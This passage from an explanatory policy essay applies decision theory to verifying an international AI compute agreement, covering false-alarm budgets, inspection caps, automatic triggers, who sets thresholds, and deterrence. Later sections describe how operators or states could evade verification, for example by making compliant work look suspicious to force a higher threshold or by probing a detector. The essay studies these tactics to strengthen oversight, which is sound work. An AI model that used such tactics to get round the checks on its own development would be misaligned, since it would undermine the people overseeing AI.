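The second column could serve as yearly false-alarm budgets, the number of needless responses of each kind that governments agree to tolerate. Here they would accept 100 needless rechecks and two needless inspections a year, and one false accusation a decade. The verifier can divide each budget by the 9,990 compliant facility-weeks to get a false-alarm rate. Two needless inspections a year allow a rate of 0.02% per facility-week for the whole process leading to an inspection.

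When a case reaches the inspection stage, inspecting first is better than accusing immediately, even though an 80% probability of violation is already enough for an accusation under the rule. If a false accusation and a miss each cost 1, accusing immediately has an expected cost of 0.2. Inspecting first has an expected cost of about 0.05, mostly because inspectors would wrongly clear 5% of violations.

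The ladder reduces false accusations but misses more violations. The detector alone would have caught 9.5 of the ten violations, and the ladder then misses nearly two of those. The verifier can recover some of them by keeping a record of cleared cases and looking again if the same operator keeps producing such cases. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for a similar reason, to deter an operator from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

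### Caps and deadlines

Some proposals already limit the number of inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow at most 20 challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, a year in any one party's territory. If all 190 facilities were in one country and every alarm led to such a visit, there would be about 109 a year. After a recheck and a query, about 19 cases would remain, just within the cap. A cap also makes a needless inspection more harmful, because an inspection used on a weak alarm may not be available for a stronger one.

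Raising a concern before inspecting takes time, however. Under the draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it. If the agreement's executive council then calls for an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to open the site. The process can therefore take six days even if the council decides immediately. In that time, a thousand H100s would complete only a fifth of a 10^24 FLOP run, but 10,000 would finish one in about three days, before the answer was due.

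For urgent cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a precautionary pause, in which the operator switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 an hour for an H100, a price they use in one of their estimates, idling 10,000 chips for six days would cost about $2.9 million, plus whatever the operator's customers lost. If the signal suggested that a large run was nearly complete, a verifier might reasonably ask for a pause before trying any of the cheaper steps.

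### The case for high sensitivity

Scher and colleagues want very sensitive verification because they believe a single hidden project could lead to human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

If that is right, the rule supports much of what the draft proposes. Suppose a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a needless inspection. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so inspectors should visit without waiting for an alarm. The draft in effect provides for this through continuous on-site verification at declared facilities.

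It also requires operators to power off their chips whenever the agreement's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used. With no useful signal, the likelihood ratio is 1. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the operator would otherwise use the chips for a violation that year, a shutdown is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about a thousandth of the harm the violation would do. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle for a year would cost about $175 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the violation would have to do more than about $175 billion of harm. Anyone who expects such a violation to cause extinction will think $175 million is a low price for the shutdown.

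Most runs above the limit would not cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about four times the 10^24 limit and gpt-oss-120B at about five times, and anyone can download both models. A hidden run slightly above the limit would probably produce nothing more dangerous than those. The expected harm from a miss is the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the missed run would cause one, and that chance should rise with the size of the run. The verifier could therefore set a lower alarm threshold for signs of a very large run than for signs of one near the limit.

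Missing a small run may also do more harm over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as one that needs 2.7 × 10^25 today. They propose restricting research on AI algorithms, partly to slow this trend.

A low threshold is not always justified, even when a miss would be catastrophic. Swets and colleagues give the example of cracks in aircraft wings. Missing a crack could kill everyone on board, but cracks are so rare that a low threshold would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm but only one case in 100,000 is a violation, the verifier should still raise an alarm only when the likelihood ratio reaches 100, meaning the evidence is 100 times as likely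 under a violation as under compliance.

### Disputed probabilities

Nobody knows how often states would violate an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that some would spend billions of dollars on secret projects and perhaps billions more on evading verification. If so, *p* should be higher than for a typical company. But such a state would also be better at hiding, which lowers the detection rate and makes each alarm weaker evidence, partly offsetting the higher *p*.

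The table keeps the same costs and varies *p*:

| Probability before the signal | Ratio needed to inspect | Ratio needed to accuse | After one alarm (95) | After two independent alarms (9,025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 | Inspect | Accuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 999 | Inspect | Accuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9,999 | Just short of an inspection | Inspect |

One alarm justifies an inspection in the first two rows and very nearly does in the third, so governments whose estimates differ a hundredfold could still make similar decisions about inspections. They would disagree more about accusations, since a single alarm is almost enough to justify one at an estimate of 1 in 100.

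A tenfold change in *p* has almost the same effect on the threshold as a tenfold change in the cost of a miss. A government that thinks cheating is common and one that thinks it is rare but disastrous may therefore want the same threshold, and they can agree on it without agreeing on how likely or how harmful cheating is.

### Secrets and political damage

Daley is more worried about what monitoring reveals. The same computing cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so someone who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. Stored data may reveal more later, when better AI is available to analyse it.

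If these risks make a needless inspection cost a tenth as much as a missed violation, instead of a hundredth, the threshold rises from 10 to 100 when *p* is 1 in 1,000. One alarm is then not quite enough to justify an inspection, but two independent alarms still are. Concern about secrets is therefore a good reason to recheck before inspecting, but a poor reason to refuse all inspections, unless a needless inspection costs about nine times as much as a missed violation.

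Daley also describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears espionage provides less data, so the other side becomes less certain and demands more access. The rule helps explain this demand, because with less data each alarm has a lower likelihood ratio and the verifier has to resolve more cases by inspection, the method that exposes the most information.

A better way to protect secrets is to make inspections less harmful to the inspected state. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and that the monitoring separates evidence of compliance from everything else. If this reduced the harm from a needless inspection tenfold, the threshold would also fall tenfold, which would have the same effect as making every alarm ten times stronger as evidence. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown filterability would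 work against a state adversary across a whole monitoring system.

The rule needs a different adjustment if false alarms could destroy the agreement. It assigns the same *C<sub>F</sub>* to every needless inspection, but a government might tolerate nine in a year and withdraw after the tenth. In that case, no fixed value of *C<sub>F</sub>* is right, and the verifier has to use the budget to protect the agreement, either by raising the threshold as the budget runs low or by keeping some inspections in reserve.

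### Automatic triggers

States may also hesitate to act on an alarm even when the evidence is good. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

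The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support for this. It took effect in 1997 and lets any member request a challenge inspection of another, but by 2021 none had done so. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. In April 2018, the United States led missile strikes on Syrian sites linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International about why Washington had not requested an inspection if its intelligence about the sites was so specific.

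One likely reason is that the state requesting an inspection bears much of the cost of being wrong, while every member benefits if it is right. Suppose the requesting state bears the full cost of a needless inspection but receives only a tenth of the benefit of catching a violation. Its own threshold is then 100, although the right threshold for all members together is 10. No state would request an inspection after a single alarm with a ratio of 95, even though that alarm would justify one.

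An automatic trigger removes this problem. It may also reduce the political damage from a false alarm, because an inspection triggered by a numerical threshold does not imply that any government suspects a violation. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires consensus on the executive council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites.

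An automatic trigger would lead to inspections even when the alarms had an innocent explanation, though. If a new program for serving AI models set off the detector at 50 of the 190 facilities in the same week, the result would be 50 inspections. The agreement could suspend automatic inspections when many sites raise alarms at once and have engineers check the detector first. The suspension would need a time limit, since an operator might use the confusion to hide a violation.

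Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the triggers, but a verifier could do it with a false-alarm budget. If the budget is two needless inspections a year across 190 facilities, a trigger's false-alarm rate must be no more than 0.02% per facility-week. By the rule of three, the verifier would need about 15,000 facility-weeks without a false trigger to show this with 95% confidence, which would take about 18 months at all 190 facilities. During that time, the trigger could start rechecks and private queries instead of inspections. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so the facilities' work could be quite different by the end of the trial.

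### Who sets the threshold

Engineers can measure detection and false-alarm rates, but they cannot decide how bad a false accusation would be. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

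Negotiators would probably find it easier to agree on a false-alarm budget than on *p*, since stating *p* means saying how likely the other side is to cheat. The number of false alarms barely depends on *p*, so governments can negotiate the budget without discussing *p*. The agreement would also need a minimum detection rate, because a detector that never raises an alarm would stay within any budget. Independent testers could check the detection rate by staging violations.

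An agreed threshold would govern only joint action. Scher and colleagues propose giving the United States and China all the information the technical body collects and letting each run its own verification effort. Either government could therefore become convinced of a violation before the evidence met the agreed threshold. The agreed process can delay a public accusation only if both governments trust it enough to wait.

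### How thresholds change behaviour

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on the threshold. Suppose an operator gains *G* from a violation that goes undetected and loses *L* if the verifier catches it. With a detection rate of *D*, cheating pays only if (1 − *D*)*G* is greater than *DL*, so the verifier deters it when

$$D>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the penalty for being caught is four times the gain from cheating, a detection rate of 20% is enough to deter it. If a government expects a secret model to give it a decisive advantage worth nine times the penalty, the detection rate must be above 90%.

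When deterrence works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false. A verifier that judged its detector only by precision would think it useless and raise the threshold, which could make cheating worthwhile again. The verifier therefore needs to commit to continuing inspections even when they find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a model in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. In this model, the inspector does better by announcing a strategy and being bound by it, an advantage known as inspector leadership. The strategy can be random, so the inspected party may know how likely a visit is without knowing when one will come.

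An operator can also influence the threshold. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers inspectors who monitor a reactor by the particles it emits and must keep false alarms below 5%. The inspected country can choose an arrangement that makes compliance look as suspicious as possible, which forces the inspectors to raise their threshold and miss more violations. In the paper, inspectors therefore plan for the arrangement that is worst for them. An AI operator could similarly run lawful work that sets off many alarms and then demand a higher threshold for its site.

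A verifier could leave the threshold unchanged and let that operator face more checks. Baker and colleagues note that the burden of focused investigations gives operators a reason to keep their side of the process in order. The extra checks would be unfair to an honest operator whose work is unusual for good reasons, unless the verifier recorded that work as a known exception after inspectors examined it.

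These incentives affect what the verifier should publish. Knowing what raises an alarm helps honest operators, who can declare unusual work in advance, but it also helps violators, as Rahman and Tajdari found when they let an attacker examine their classifier. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel should test the system for weaknesses, keep its methods secret where necessary, and release its conclusions with margins of uncertainty. The verifier could likewise publish the budgets, the response to each level of evidence and the yearly number of false alarms, while keeping exact scores and detector designs confidential. Every party could then see if false alarms exceeded the budget and ask for a correction before a government used the errors as a reason to withdraw.
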